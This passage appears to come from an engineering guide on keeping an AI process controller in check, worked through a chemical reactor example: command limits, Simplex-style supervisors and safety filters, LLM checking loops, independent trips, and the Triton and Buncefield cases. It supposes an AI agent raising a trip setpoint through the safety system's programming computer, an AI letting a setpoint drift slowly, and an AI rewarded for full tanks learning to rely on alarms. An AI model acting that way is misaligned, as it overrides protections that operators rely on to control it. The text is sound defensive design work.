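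Engineers could keep a similar total for the AI's setpoint. For example, each minute the controller could add the number of degrees by which the setpoint exceeds 152 °C, and alert the operator when the total reaches 60. A setpoint held at 158 °C would trigger an alert after 10 minutes and one held at 155 °C after 20, while 152 °C would never trigger one. A rate limit would not restrict any of these setpoints once they stopped changing.

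Cumulative limits can also allow slow drift if they have no fixed starting point. A limit of 2 °C in any hour lets the setpoint rise from 150 to 158 °C in four hours. A limit of 4 °C from the last value an operator confirmed, here 150 °C, would stop the rise at 154 °C until an operator confirmed a new value.

### Limits that block a needed move

A rate limit meant to slow the AI's errors can also delay a necessary correction. At 165 °C, the reactor's feed needs to be cut to about 70% of normal. If the AI has been running it at 110% and the limit allows changes of 2% of normal per minute, the cut takes 20 minutes, but the reactor may trip after only 5.

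Engineers can avoid much of this by setting different limits for increases and decreases. The AI could cut the feed immediately but raise it only slowly, and raise the coolant ceiling immediately but lower it only slowly. It could also lower the setpoint quickly, though not below 140 °C, where unreacted material would build up.

Cumulative and count limits need similar care, since routine moves can use up an allowance before an emergency. In one of Joo and Kim's tasks, the agents had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed the setpoint to rise by only about 0.5 °C. A setpoint at that limit was still within the target band, but in one run the agent used up the allowance and kept requesting further increases. The chamber had not reached the band when the run ended after 41 minutes. Earlier experiments had left the chamber warm, so the limit may not have been the only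 cause. On the reactor, engineers could exempt feed cuts and increases in cooling from the allowance.

For some equipment, neither direction of change is always safe. At the Bremanger dam, opening or closing the outlet at the wrong time could do harm. Rate limits in both directions may block a necessary change, so operators need a way to override the rate limits on the AI's commands while staying within a safe range. The reactor's trip should bypass all these limits, because even a short delay could defeat its purpose.

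## Supervising the AI with a simpler controller

Fixed limits block some commands that would be harmless under current conditions. A supervisor that monitors the state of the plant can allow more of these commands. It leaves the AI in control while a simpler controller could still return the process to a safe state, and switches to that controller before the process reaches a state it couldn't recover from.

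### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as software for process control and dates it to about twenty years earlier. The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

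The architecture has three parts:

- An untrusted controller, here the AI, normally runs the plant. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A fallback controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.
- A switch, also verified in advance, reads the state of the plant at every step. It passes on the AI's command as long as the fallback could still recover, and otherwise gives control to the fallback.

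The standard examples come from aircraft. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, cites the Boeing 777, which pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with an older one based on the 747's. The fallback can be as simple as a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, which Auto GCAS uses to stop aircraft from flying into the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

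An owner might prefer to install three AI controllers and let them vote. Sha's paper gives a reason to doubt this. It models the chance that software runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the software's complexity, E the effort spent on developing it and k a constant. Take kCt = 1 and E = 10. One version then succeeds with probability 0.90. Three versions that share the same effort succeed with probability 0.74 each, and a two-out-of-three vote with 0.83. A much larger budget would favour the vote, but only if the versions fail independently, which nobody has a reliable way to ensure. A single program with a tenth of the complexity reaches 0.99 for the same effort. The formula is crude, but it shows why Sha put the effort into a small, simple core.

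### Switching early enough

The switch can't wait until the reactor reaches its limit, just as a driver can't wait until the wall to brake. Suppose the fallback stops the feed and opens the coolant valve fully. These actions take two minutes to have an effect, and the contents go on heating at 3 °C a minute in the meantime. The material still in the vessel then adds another 4 °C. The latest switching temperature is

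T_switch = 180 − (3 × 2) − 4 = 170 °C

so the fallback has to take over before 170 °C to keep the reactor below its trip.

Delays between readings and thermometer error lower this threshold. If the switch reads the temperature once a minute, the contents can warm by 3 °C between readings, so the threshold falls to 167 °C. If the thermometer may also be off by 2 °C, the threshold falls to 165 °C. The allowances then take up half of the 30 °C between normal running and the trip.

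The threshold also depends on what the fallback can do. A weaker fallback might open the coolant valve but leave the feed at its normal rate. With the earlier heat figures for this reactor, the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it above 160 °C. With the same two-minute delay, that fallback could rescue the reactor only from temperatures below 154 °C, which is 4 °C above normal running.

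Most plants have more than one measurement to consider. Engineers then look for a recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the process back without breaking any limit. In Sha's method they describe the region with a formula such as

V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ 1

where x lists how far each measurement is from its target and P is a matrix of constants. The formula describes an ellipsoid, and engineers compute the largest one that fits inside the plant's limits. If the fallback takes over anywhere inside it, the process stays inside and settles at its targets.

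This calculation needs a good model of the plant. Foo notes that chemical processes typically lack a precise one, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. That is a serious restriction for the reactor, because few owners would agree to test a recovery from 169 °C with a full charge in the vessel. The engineers would have to extrapolate from milder trials.

The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returned control as soon as the temperature fell below the threshold, the AI could immediately push the temperature back up. Engineers could require that the temperature stay below 155 °C for half an hour and that an operator approve the return.

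### When nobody has verified the fallback either

The original architecture makes no demands on the AI, but it needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe, and such a proof can be hard to produce. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. They treat both controllers as black boxes and check their output while the system runs. Each step works as follows:

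1. The AI proposes one command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The switch simulates the plan with a model of the plant.
4. If every predicted state is within limits, the switch stores the plan and carries out its first command.
5. If not, or if the check takes too long, the switch carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

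The stored plan must be permanently safe, meaning the plant stays within its limits even if the plan's last command continues forever. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system then never leaves its limits, whatever either controller does. Their proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and the switch only replaces one safe plan with another, so the system always has a safe plan to follow.

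A switch that refused every plan would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that the AI will be of any use. A second theorem shows that the AI's command always goes through if the AI never proposes a command from which recovery is impossible, and if the backup controller and the switch both work perfectly.

In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks flew a group of F-16s across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. With the checks in place, all 15 crossed and kept 1,500 feet apart. However, the checks are only as good as the model they use, and the motion of an aircraft is much better understood than the chemistry in many reactors.

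Mehmood and colleagues also plan for a controller that produces no output, for example because it is stuck in a loop. The switch waits for a set time and then uses a default. They suggest running the black-box controllers on separate hardware so that a crash can't also stop the switch. Both precautions would suit an AI system in a plant, where a stalled program is probably more common than a dangerous command.

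### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the AI's command completely. A safety filter changes it only as far as safety requires. If u_AI is the AI's command and u the one that reaches the plant, the filter solves

minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to u being safe in the present state

A command that is already safe passes through unchanged.

One way to define "safe" here is a control barrier function. Engineers choose a margin h that is positive while the plant is within its limits, and require

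dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The margin between the plant and its limit may shrink each minute by no more than a fixed fraction of what is left. The plant must therefore approach more slowly as it gets closer to the limit, so it never crosses it.

For the reactor, let h = 175 − T and let the margin shrink by at most 10% a minute. The condition becomes

dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (175 − T)

The filter then lets the contents heat by up to 2.5 °C a minute at 150 °C, 1 °C at 165 °C and 0.1 °C at 174 °C. If the AI requests a feed rate at 165 °C that would heat the contents by 2 °C a minute, and reducing that rate by a fifth would halve the heating, the filter reduces it by a fifth. Even an AI that always heated the reactor as fast as the filter allowed would take about 9 minutes to go from 150 °C to the alarm, compared with 5 minutes without the filter.

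The condition assumes that a new command affects the heating rate at once, but the reactor takes two minutes to respond. If the AI had slowly brought the contents to 174 °C, within the filter's limits, and the heating rate then jumped to 3 °C a minute, the contents would reach 184 °C even with the fallback. Engineers should therefore use h = 170 − T, which halves the permitted heating rate at 165 °C to 0.5 °C a minute. The filter also works only if at least one available command meets the condition. At 165 °C and normal feed, the reaction gives off about 283 units of heat and full cooling removes 200, so a filter that could change only the coolant might have no safe command to send.

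A predictive safety filter looks further ahead than a barrier function. It searches for a series of commands that begins as close as possible to the AI's command, keeps every predicted state within limits and ends in a state the fallback can hold. It sends only the first command, then repeats the search. The calculation resembles model predictive control, but its purpose is to keep the plant within limits rather than to optimise it. It takes more computing, but engineers don't have to find a suitable barrier function h in advance, which is difficult when many quantities interact.

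The table shows how the four methods would treat two commands when the reactor is at 168 °C. It assumes that checks run once a minute and that heating continues at the same rate until the fallback takes effect.

| Method | Command that heats by 0.5 °C a minute | Command that heats by 3 °C a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex, switching at 167 °C | The fallback is already in control | The fallback is already in control |
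| Black-Box Simplex | Passes; the plan peaks at 173.5 °C | Refused, because the plan would reach 181 °C; the stored plan runs |
| Barrier filter with h = 170 − T | Cut to 0.2 °C a minute | Cut to 0.2 °C a minute |
| Predictive filter | Passes | Cut to about 2.6 °C a minute |

The two methods that simulate a plan can give the AI more freedom than the fixed threshold, depending on which faults the simulation includes. If the coolant pump could fail at any moment, the check has to assume the temperature will rise 3 °C a minute whatever the AI asks for. The predicted temperature is then 181 °C for both commands, so the AI gets no extra freedom.

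### Language models in a checking loop

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a similar loop built around language models. A monitoring agent detects that the plant has left its normal range, and an action agent proposes a response. A digital twin (a simulation of the plant) tests the response, and a validation agent checks the outcome. If the check fails, a re-prompting agent sends a description of the fault to the action agent, which tries again. After a set number of failures, control is supposed to pass to a conservative fallback or a person.

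The first test used maps of operating states, each with a list of permitted moves. The model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on its first attempt in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on map size, and always succeeded within five retries. On the two largest maps, a small open model, Llama 3.2, found a valid route only 25% of the time at first and 30% after retries. It tended to repeat routes it had already tried, despite instructions to avoid them. Retrying therefore helps only if the model uses the feedback. Ordinary route-finding software solves such maps without error, so the test measures how well the loop works but doesn't show that a language model is needed.

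In the second test, the models controlled two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The abstract reports performance similar to a conventional controller's. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average temperature error was 35% higher than the conventional controller's. In simulation it was almost three times as high, and the other language models did worse.

Delay was a bigger problem, because a decision on the real equipment took 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst. The heaters kept running on the old command, so the temperatures had changed by the time the model answered, which often led to further retries. In the simulated tests, the researchers paused the plant while the model ran, but the example reactor can't be paused and could heat up by 3.7 °C in 73 seconds.

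These models are old, and current ones may well control the heaters better, but a better model would not fix two weaknesses in the design. First, the agent that checked the heaters' power was itself a language model, instructed to run a checking tool and repeat the result. A short piece of code could have passed on the result without any risk of garbling it. Second, both tests lacked the promised fallback, which matters most in a plant when the retries run out. At that point, the first test kept the last route and the second applied the best command available.

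The paper also shows why the simulation has to be separate from the model. A language model predicting a heater's temperature by itself gave a rise of 3.7 °C between the 3rd and the 30th second, while the equations gave 0.5 °C.

Misra and colleagues, whose ADMITBench paper shares two authors with this work, cite other systems that combine deterministic checks with a bounded fallback. They note that ADMITBench is not a real-time switching controller and does not have the guarantees of one. A model that passes the benchmark therefore still needs a supervisor when it runs.

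### What the proofs do not yet cover

A language model can also sit above a conventional controller and adjust its targets every few seconds or minutes. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of such systems, recommend this arrangement and analyse it with the existing mathematics of control over unreliable networks. A slow answer acts as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a hallucination as a disturbance. They write the model's output as

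θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal value and δ the error. If the controller below responds smoothly, the error in its command is at most L · |δ|, where L measures how strongly it reacts. A bounded error from the model then produces a bounded disturbance in the plant, and a controller that tolerates such disturbances stays stable.

Du and Chan call this a "design template, not a theorem". The template assumes that large errors are rare and that someone knows how rare, but this is the hardest number to obtain for a plant in trouble. They identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem, and find that more capable models often come with weaker formal assurances.

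Fixed limits can bound the error in the AI's setpoints. If the receiving controller accepts only setpoints from 140 to 155 °C, any accepted setpoint is wrong by at most 15 °C, however badly the model fails. But if the reactor's controller moves the coolant valve by 5% of its travel for each degree, a 15 °C error can shift the valve by 75%. Engineers still have to show that the reactor can withstand that shift.

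### When the assumptions fail

The reactor's switching point of 170 °C depends on a model of the plant, which can go out of date. If unreacted material has built up in the vessel, the contents might heat at 5 °C a minute rather than 3 °C, and a fallback that took over at 170 °C would let them reach 184 °C. If instead deposits in the cooling jacket lengthened the delay from two minutes to three, the contents would reach 183 °C. Engineers should therefore repeat the calculation after changes to the process, and periodically measure the delay by testing the fallback during normal running.

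The supervisor also depends on accurate sensors. If the thermometer reads 20 °C too low, a switch set at 170 °C acts at a true 190 °C, which is too late. A digital twin that starts from the same reading has the same fault, since it simulates a reactor 20 °C cooler than the real one. The supervisor should therefore have its own thermometer, or at least compare two and hand over to the fallback when they disagree.

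A fallback that worked in testing may not work from the state the AI has left the plant in. Even a well-designed controller can cause trouble if it accumulates error while idle. The fallback's rule for the coolant valve includes a term, K_i · ∫e dt, that adds up past error, measured as temperature minus target. Suppose the AI runs the reactor at 148 °C for an hour while the fallback keeps calculating in the background with a target of 150 °C. The total reaches −120 degree-minutes. If K_i is 0.5% per degree-minute, the fallback takes over with a command to close the valve by 60%, just when the reactor needs cooling. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller track the valve's actual position. A more basic mistake is to use a fallback that depends on the same coolant pump whose breakdown caused the emergency.

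The checker should not be a language model. A language model that checks another's commands can make similar mistakes, and nobody can verify it as Simplex requires for the switch. It can still give the operator useful comments, as long as ordinary code makes the decision.

### Going back to conventional or manual control

In their OT guidance, CISA and its partner agencies ask for a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Plants should update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Owners should also agree with vendors under what conditions operators can switch off AI features, and ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. This matters most when the AI is built into a controller, because switching off the AI must not also switch off the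 control loop.

The guidance lets owners choose the thresholds. Two would be useful on the reactor. The first would be for poor performance. If the AI's ten-minute temperature forecasts were wrong by more than 3 °C for half an hour, the ordinary controller could take over at 150 °C with the coolant ceiling fully open, and production would continue. The second would be the emergency switch at 167 °C, which stops the feed. With only the second threshold, a failing AI would stay in control until it had almost caused an accident.

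Manual control suits the first threshold much better than the second. The trip comes 5 minutes after the alarm, but the operator has to start stopping the feed before the temperature reaches 170 °C, which leaves 100 seconds to understand the situation and respond. The emergency fallback therefore has to be automatic, though a person can take over once the temperature is falling. If the fallback fails, the separate safety instrumented system can still trip the reactor.

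### Processes that cannot simply stop

All of these designs need a safe state that the system can reach. Mehmood and colleagues give the examples of a car, which can pull over and stop, and a drone, which can land. Their aircraft can't stop, so the safe plan is to fly in separate circles that don't intersect, until people can intervene.

Many plants resemble the aircraft more than the car. When the reactor's feed stops, the material already in the vessel goes on reacting. If cooling fails as well, the heat that this material can still release decides how hot the contents get. With the earlier figures of 1,000 kg and 2 kJ per kilogram per degree, a reactor at 170 °C stays below the trip only if that heat is less than

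1,000 × 2 × 10 = 20,000 kJ

With 40,000 kJ left to release, the reactor could reach 190 °C without any feed. A supervisor that monitors only the temperature would not detect this. It should also estimate how much unreacted material the reactor holds and stop the AI from letting too much build up, which can happen, for example, when the reactor runs too cold.

A power grid has no safe off state either, because generation has to match demand continuously and a blackout is itself the harm. During a flood, leaving a dam's gates where they are can be the worst choice. In such cases engineers have to design a holding state, the equivalent of flying in circles, and check that the plant can stay in it until people arrive. For the reactor, this might be a low feed rate with full cooling. If the night crew needs 40 minutes to reach the site, the coolant supply and its backup power have to last longer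 than that.

The AI may then operate only where the fallback can still reach the holding state. The longer the fallback takes to get there, the earlier the switch has to act and the less room the AI has to save energy. If engineers can't find a holding state the fallback can reliably reach, they have no basis for a Simplex switch, and the AI should stay in an advisory role.

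## Keeping interlocks and safety instrumented systems independent of the AI

The reactor's fallback controller takes over at 167 °C, so the trip at 180 °C is needed only if the fallback has failed or responded too late. By then, an error has got past the range limits, the supervisor and probably the operator. The trip can still protect the reactor as long as none of those failures has also disabled it. Engineers therefore keep shutdown equipment separate from the AI and from everything the AI can change.

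### Interlocks, trips and relief valves

Four kinds of equipment can protect the reactor without waiting for a person.

| Equipment | Example on the reactor | How someone could change it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardwired interlock | A flow switch cuts power to the feed pump when the coolant stops | Rewire it on site | Welded contact, corroded switch |
| Programmed interlock | The PLC refuses to start the feed pump unless coolant is flowing | Load a new program into the PLC | Programming error, PLC failure |
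| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | A separate thermometer, logic unit and valve stop the feed at 180 °C | Load a new program from the SIS's engineering computer | Stuck valve, faulty thermometer, bypass |
| Relief valve | A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure exceeds a set value | Adjust the spring, or close another valve in the same pipe | Blockage, corrosion, too small an opening |

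No command from a computer can change a hardwired interlock or a relief valve, so both give good protection against AI errors. But wiring is best suited to short rules, since a rule that compared ten measurements would need so many relays that few engineers could check it. A relief valve acts only once the pressure is already dangerous, and the hot contents it releases must be piped somewhere safe.

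*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes how safety systems ran on relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers objected that software was harder to verify than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and that people could change it too easily. Programmable systems spread anyway, because they can report many of their own faults and can handle plants too complex for relays. A modern SIS therefore usually contains software, which the AI must not be able to access.

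### Protection on grids and pipelines

On a power grid, protection relays do the work of the SIS. A relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker when a short circuit makes the current too high. A common rule for the delay in seconds is

t = 0.14 · M / ((I / I_s)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the current, I_s the setting above which the relay starts to act, and M a multiplier that engineers choose. With M at 1 and a current ten times the setting, the breaker opens after about 3.0 seconds. If someone doubles I_s, the same fault lasts 4.3 seconds. The line carries the fault current for longer, and a relay further upstream may open first and black out a larger area. Many modern relays accept new settings over a network. An AI system that manages those settings is inside the protection layer, even if it never operates a breaker.

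On a pipeline, a pressure trip stops the pumps or closes a valve before the pressure exceeds what the pipe can withstand, and relief valves may divert liquid into a tank. The trip can be dangerous itself, because stopping a moving liquid suddenly raises the pressure by

ΔP = ρ · c · Δv

where ρ is the liquid's density, c the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv the drop in the liquid's speed. For oil with a density of 850 kg/m³, a wave speed of 1,000 m/s and a flow that stops from 2 m/s, the rise is 1.7 MPa, about 17 times atmospheric pressure. Engineers therefore choose a closing time that suits the highest expected flow. An AI that doubled the flow from 1 to 2 m/s would double the surge from a sudden closure. It would have made the trip more dangerous without any access to it.

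### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries, requires owners to consider separating the sensors, logic, valves or breakers, and wiring of the SIS from those used for ordinary control. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from a British industry group called the 61508 Association, explains that separation reduces failures with a common cause, makes the SIS easier to assess and secure, and lets engineers change the ordinary controls without disturbing the SIS.

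The freedom to change controls without affecting the safety system is more valuable with AI. Engineers already change ordinary controls far more often than safety systems, and a vendor might update an AI model every month. If the model shared a controller with the safety trip, the owner might have to show again after each update that the trip still worked.

The standard does not demand complete physical separation. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements:

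- Air-gapped: the two systems have separate controllers, networks and engineering computers, often from different suppliers.
- Interfaced: a simple data link connects the two controllers.
- Integrated: the controllers stay separate but share a network, and sometimes an engineering computer.
- Common: one controller runs both the ordinary control program and the safety program.

In 2017, "integrated" systems were becoming more widespread, while "common" systems were still rare. Products for all four arrangements can be independently certified, but the certificate doesn't cover how a site uses them. If one team engineers the control and safety systems on the same computer, its members can make the same mistake in both, and an AI agent with access to that computer may be able to reach both. A mistake can also be repeated if an AI model writes the safety logic after helping to write the ordinary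 control program.

The IEC standard has one clause on ordinary control as a protection layer and another on common-cause failures. Kenexis, a consultancy, explains in a podcast that the first clause limits the risk reduction an owner may claim for the basic process control system to a factor of 10, so the owner has to assume that the system fails at least one time in ten. Kenexis also says the control system can count for at most two items in each accident scenario. If it caused the problem, that usually counts as one, which leaves room for one safeguard in the same system.

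The factor of 10 applies to much of the protection that engineers might build around an AI. The reactor's 155 °C setpoint limit, programmed interlocks and fallback controller may all run in ordinary controllers. Even an engineer who has proved that the fallback's program is correct cannot claim that the fallback fails only once in 1,000 demands, unless the site builds and maintains it as a safety system. The proof does not cover a broken power supply or a valve that someone has wired backwards.

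Adding a spare controller doesn't remove the limit. Kenexis's speaker, Ed Marszal, insists that a control system with a hot standby, a second controller ready to take over, does not count as redundant for this purpose. If the standby runs the same program, both controllers will have the same wrong temperature limit when the program contains one.

### A safety system within reach of attackers

In 2017, attackers got into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they reached it through the plant's IT and OT networks and installed the Triton malware. The malware altered the software in the memory of Schneider Electric safety controllers and gave the attackers complete remote control of them. The attackers could have kept the plant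 running in a dangerous state. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

Bugs in the malware prevented this. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and automatically shut down the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The controllers' design helped, since they responded to a fault by moving the plant to a safe state. But the owner was also lucky, because better malware might not have caused a fault.

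Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the plant had a separate SIS, but someone had connected it to the operations network, against standard practice. The physical key switch on the safety controller was also in "program mode", which allows changes to the program. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the key, store it securely, and set up an alarm for whenever the switch is in program mode. The FBI adds that the SIS's engineering computers should connect only to the safety network.

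No AI took part in the attack, and an AI error is very unlikely to reproduce anything so specialised. But an AI agent might not need malware. If it could use the SIS's engineering computer while the controller's key switch was in program mode, it could raise the reactor's trip temperature from 180 to 200 °C with the ordinary programming tools. If the switch were set to run and the key locked in a drawer, a person would first have to go to the controller and switch it to program mode.

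### How often a trip fails

The standards grade each safety function, such as stopping the reactor's feed at 180 °C, by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The level applies to that function, not to the SIS as a whole. Lundteigen gives the ranges that IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, sets for each level.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (PFD), for less than one demand a year | Dangerous failures an hour, for one or more demands a year |
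| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level also determines how strictly the owner and suppliers have to design, program and check the function, because a probability calculated from hardware data doesn't account for many human mistakes. Some industries don't use level 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although railway signalling relies on it.

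For rare demands, engineers can estimate the PFD from two numbers. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that give no sign of themselves, such as a shut-off valve that has stuck open. Let T be the time between tests that would reveal them. The chance that the trip has failed by a time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over the whole interval is

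PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Suppose the reactor's trip develops one hidden failure a century on average (λ = 0.01 a year) and the staff test it once a year. Its PFD is then 0.005, so it fails about once in 200 demands and falls within safety integrity level 2.

### When the AI makes the trip act more often

Suppose the reactor needed its trip about once every two years before the AI arrived, and needs it five times a year afterwards. Five was also the number of badly wrong setpoints a year in the earlier example of an AI with no limits on its commands. The trip's hardware is the same, but it now has more than one demand a year, so the standards judge it by its hourly failure rate. A rate of 0.01 a year is

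0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour

which is only level 1.

The measure changes because multiplying the demand rate by the PFD can overstate the accident rate. Five demands a year and a PFD of 0.005 would give 0.025 accidents a year. But the trip has only 0.01 dangerous failures a year, and if the staff repair it after each accident, those failures can't cause more than 0.01 accidents a year.

A better estimate starts from the failure. A hidden failure leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test. With δ demands a year arriving at random and a time r left until the test, the chance of that is 1 − e^(−δr). The failure can happen at any point in the interval, so r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to T. Averaging over r gives

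accident rate = λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−δT)) / (δT)]

The table uses this formula with the same λ and yearly tests.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents | Level the trip can claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,070 years | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0021 | 470 years | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0080 | 125 years | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0098 | 102 years | 1 |

Increasing demands from one every two years to five a year almost quadruples the accident rate. At higher demand rates, the accident rate levels off near λ, because a demand almost always occurs before a test can find the hidden failure. An AI that kept the reactor steadier, reducing demands from one every two years to one every ten, would cut the accident rate to about a quarter.

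Testing the trip every month instead of every year would cut the accident rate at five demands a year to 0.0018, slightly lower than before the AI was installed. The trip would still be at level 1, because its hourly failure rate does not depend on how often it is tested. An owner who needs level 2 therefore has to fit better equipment or reduce the number of demands. Reducing demands by tightening the limits on the AI is probably cheaper.

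Trips are easy to count, unlike the AI's error rate in an emergency. If the reactor trips twice in the AI's first six months, the owner already has good reason to find out why and to recalculate how much risk reduction to credit to the trip.

### AI inside the safety function

Engineers could also use AI in the trip itself, for example to recognise a dangerous reaction before the temperature reaches 180 °C. Lundteigen writes that the current version of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit this, and gives her view of the difficulties:

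- Training data specifies an AI system's behaviour only implicitly, so engineers have no exact specification to check it against.
- Nobody can review a trained model for design faults in the way they would review ordinary code.
- Safety programs have to be simple enough to verify fully. In one supplier's safety controllers, programmers may not even use loops in one of the permitted languages.
- A trip has to behave as specified every time, but an AI system may behave unexpectedly if its training data was incomplete or its performance has declined.

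She also presents the counterargument that an AI system might respond correctly to situations its designers did not foresee. Supporters could add that engineers once raised similar objections to programmable controllers. That comparison is limited, because an engineer can read a controller's program line by line, and the software rules in IEC 61508 are based on that kind of checking.

Testing is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a trip fails less than one time in 100, the upper limit for safety integrity level 2, a site would need 299 correct responses in a row. Level 3 would require about 3,000. Few plants have that many emergencies in their lifetimes, so most of the tests would have to be simulations, which may leave out the same conditions that the training data does. Language models are even further from qualifying because their error rates are far above these targets.

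TR 5469, a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Can make automatic decisions inside the safety system | A learned model decides when to trip |
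| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making such decisions | A model looks for faults in the SIS's thermometer |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system | A model helps to design the trip |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The AI sets the feed rate, which changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A model reads a copy of old data to plan maintenance |

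It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently at any usage level from A1 to C. It describes deep-learning models as likely to fall into Class II or III.

The report's example of level C is an AI that changes the number of demands on a safety system. The reactor's AI would therefore be level C even if no cable connected it to the SIS. To argue for level D, the engineers would also have to show that the AI's worst outputs cannot push the reactor towards its trip. Besides preventing trips, range limits and a supervisor could provide that evidence, so they may determine whether an owner can use a Class III model on the reactor at all.

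TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will set them. Part 1 will contain the requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. They will cover AI within safety functions, AI used to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, as on the reactor. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body. Part 3 will contain examples. That document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is published, an owner who wants AI inside a trip has no settled standard to meet, and the safest course is to keep AI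 out of the trip.

### The switch that did not work at Buncefield

A missing padlock was enough to defeat the safety system at the Buncefield oil depot in England, without an attack like the one in the Triton case. *Buncefield*, the 2011 accident report by the regulators (the Competent Authority), describes a petrol tank with two forms of level control. A gauge showed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms. A separate high-level switch was meant to close the incoming pipelines automatically if the tank became too full.

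At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. None of the three alarms sounded, because all of them depended on that gauge. The independent switch did not work either. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6:00. Over 40 people were injured, none fatally, and the fire burned for five days.

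The switch had a test lever. After each test, someone had to padlock the lever in the horizontal position, because the lower position disabled the switch. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit one. The supplier had not told them otherwise.

The formula PFD ≈ λT/2 assumes that every test leaves the equipment in working order. If instead a fraction p of tests leave the trip disabled until the next one, the formula becomes roughly

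PFD ≈ p + λT/2

If p is 1%, the reactor trip's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.005 to 0.015, which drops the trip to safety integrity level 1. Monthly tests would reduce that probability only to about 0.010, because each test is another chance to make the mistake. After the accident, the supplier added a more effective safeguard, a pin that stops the lever from moving below the horizontal.

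The depot's supervisors had also come to use the protective alarms in normal operation to tell when a tank was nearly full, and sometimes let the level pass the first alarm or even the second. An AI rewarded for filling tanks as full as possible might learn to do the same. The alarm or trip would then act every day, and a hidden failure in it would soon cause an accident.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and staff often got it working again without recording the fault. An emergency stop button on the control screen had never worked because nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, so a conventional rule could have caught the stuck gauge without any AI.

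The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks. Such equipment would have helped, but a better switch would still have failed if it had the same lever and no padlock.

### Bypasses and shared sensors

Staff often have to bypass a trip to test or repair it. During the bypass, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1. An eight-hour bypass once a year adds about 0.001 to the trip's average PFD for the year. If someone leaves the bypass in place for 30 days by mistake, it adds 0.082, which raises the reactor trip's PFD from 0.005 to about 0.087, near the bottom of level 1. At Buncefield, a busy petrol tank had operated for at least nine months with no independent switch.

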